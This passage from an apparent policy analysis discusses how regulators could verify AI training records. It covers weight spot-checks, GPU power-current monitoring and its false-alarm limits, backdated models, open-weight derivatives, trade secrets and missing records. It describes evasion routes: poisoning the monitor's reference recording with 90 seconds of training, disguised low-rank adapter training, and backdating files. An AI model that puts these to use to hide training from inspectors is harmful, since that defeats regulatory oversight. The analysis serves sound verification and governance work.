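Shavit's random copies of the weights would also reveal runs that a developer had left out of its records. Inspectors would have to make about 24,300 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) among 100,000 chips, but only 60 to catch a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Retraining an old model usually takes far less compute than training a new one, so the runs that matter most for an identity rule would be the hardest to catch this way.

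Inspectors could instead monitor the chips continuously from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of data. A program learned to recognize the declared work, in this case answering queries and sitting idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It was given no examples of a model being trained.

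The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, across five ways of disguising it. On a separate test day it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and spent less than half an hour answering queries, so the false-alarm rate in a busy data centre could be much higher.

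The weak point is the reference recording, which the inspector has to make on the developer's own chip. If the recording leaves out a type of declared work, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip does that work, so the inspector notices the mistake. But a developer that secretly trains during the recording can cause a failure that nobody notices. Kimpson's system used one recording to learn the declared work and another to set the alarm level. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the second recording was enough to hide the hardest case completely. The monitor still raised no alarms during declared work and caught undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the monitor with training that closely resembles declared work.

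Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a 168-million-parameter model, and the disguises didn't adapt to the detector. It also left out the disguise that has worked best elsewhere. Two earlier 2026 studies identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but their detection rates fell as low as 48% and 43% for a disguised form of low-rank adapter training. One of the studies raised its rate to at least 98% by adding a second test.

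An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Scientific computing also triggers it, as does a training run that discards every update. The inspector still has to find out what the work was and whether the record is missing an entry.

### Backdated and unreleased models

A developer that finishes a model after the cut-off date might claim to have finished it before then. It can backdate its own files and signatures. A linked record doesn't prevent this by itself, because the links show the order of the entries but not when they were made. Evidence of the date has to come from outside the developer, such as from the regulator that received the hash, a public signing log or a customer who downloaded the file.

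The simplest rule is to exempt only models whose hash was filed on time. If the law allows late claims, cloud companies' billing records can help, because they show which customers used how many chips and when. Testing the model may also help. If it can describe events that happened after the cut-off date, someone trained it after that date. If it can't, it may still have been trained later, because the developer could have left those events out of the data.

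A model's age is hardest to prove when the developer has never released it, because no customer has a copy. The European grace period avoids this problem by covering only models on the market. A regime that also exempted internal models could accept a secret commitment in place of a published hash, but it would need some evidence that the model was finished, such as test results filed with the commitment and proof that the developer's staff were already using the model.

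### Open weights

If an open model has no developer left to keep its record, the regulator can still establish the baseline by downloading the public file and computing its hash. Anyone with an unaltered copy can then prove that their copy is exempt.

Modified copies are a bigger problem, because everyone who changed the model must have kept records. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes M without recording it, a company fine-tunes the result, and a second company buys that version. Tests on the weights can show that the purchased version comes from M, but nobody can recover how much compute the hobbyist used. The regulator could accept an upper estimate based on the chips the hobbyist had, or the second company could start again from the registered file.

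Requiring an entry for every small experiment on a home computer would be unrealistic. For open weights, Scher and colleagues aim only to prevent large modifications. A domestic regime could similarly require records only from people who sell or publish a modified version, or who use more than a set amount of compute to train it.

### Trade secrets

A full record would contain much of what a competitor wants to know, including the data, the settings and the checkpoints. The company can publish hashes of these and keep the originals private. Under the scheme by Jia and colleagues, the developer hands over only the data for the segments being inspected. In the example with 44 of 600 segments, that is about 7% of the data if the training run went through the data once.

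Shavit proposes checking the checkpoints on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the originals onto the cluster, which compares them with the hashes and reruns the segments. The inspector learns only whether they passed. The draft agreement would let inspectors see the data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what, and would forbid them to remove any storage devices. *OVIG* offers no privacy once a dispute begins.

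Zero-knowledge proofs would in theory remove the conflict, because they prove mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning, but according to *OVIG*, they still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

### When records are missing

The developer is usually the only one who could have kept the records, so a rule that made the regulator prove an unrecorded change would reward companies for losing records. Courts also commonly expect whoever relies on an exception to show that it applies. Shavit compares refusing to cooperate with verification to refusing to cooperate with a financial audit, which counts as a sign of guilt. The draft agreement goes further and presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

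That burden would be unfair for the years before the cut-off date, because developers had no reason to keep such records then and can't recreate them now. A timely hash should be enough for those years. After that date developers know the rule, so a regulator can reasonably expect a complete chain of records.

If the chain has a gap, the registered file and every version with a full record back to it are still exempt. The developer of an undocumented version could return to the last documented one while looking for the missing evidence or applying for a licence, much as Tan and colleagues' gate quarantines a model instead of rejecting it. Customers would lose some improvements but keep a working model. If the developer had falsified the record, the regulator could punish the developer and give customers who had relied on the signed entries time to switch.
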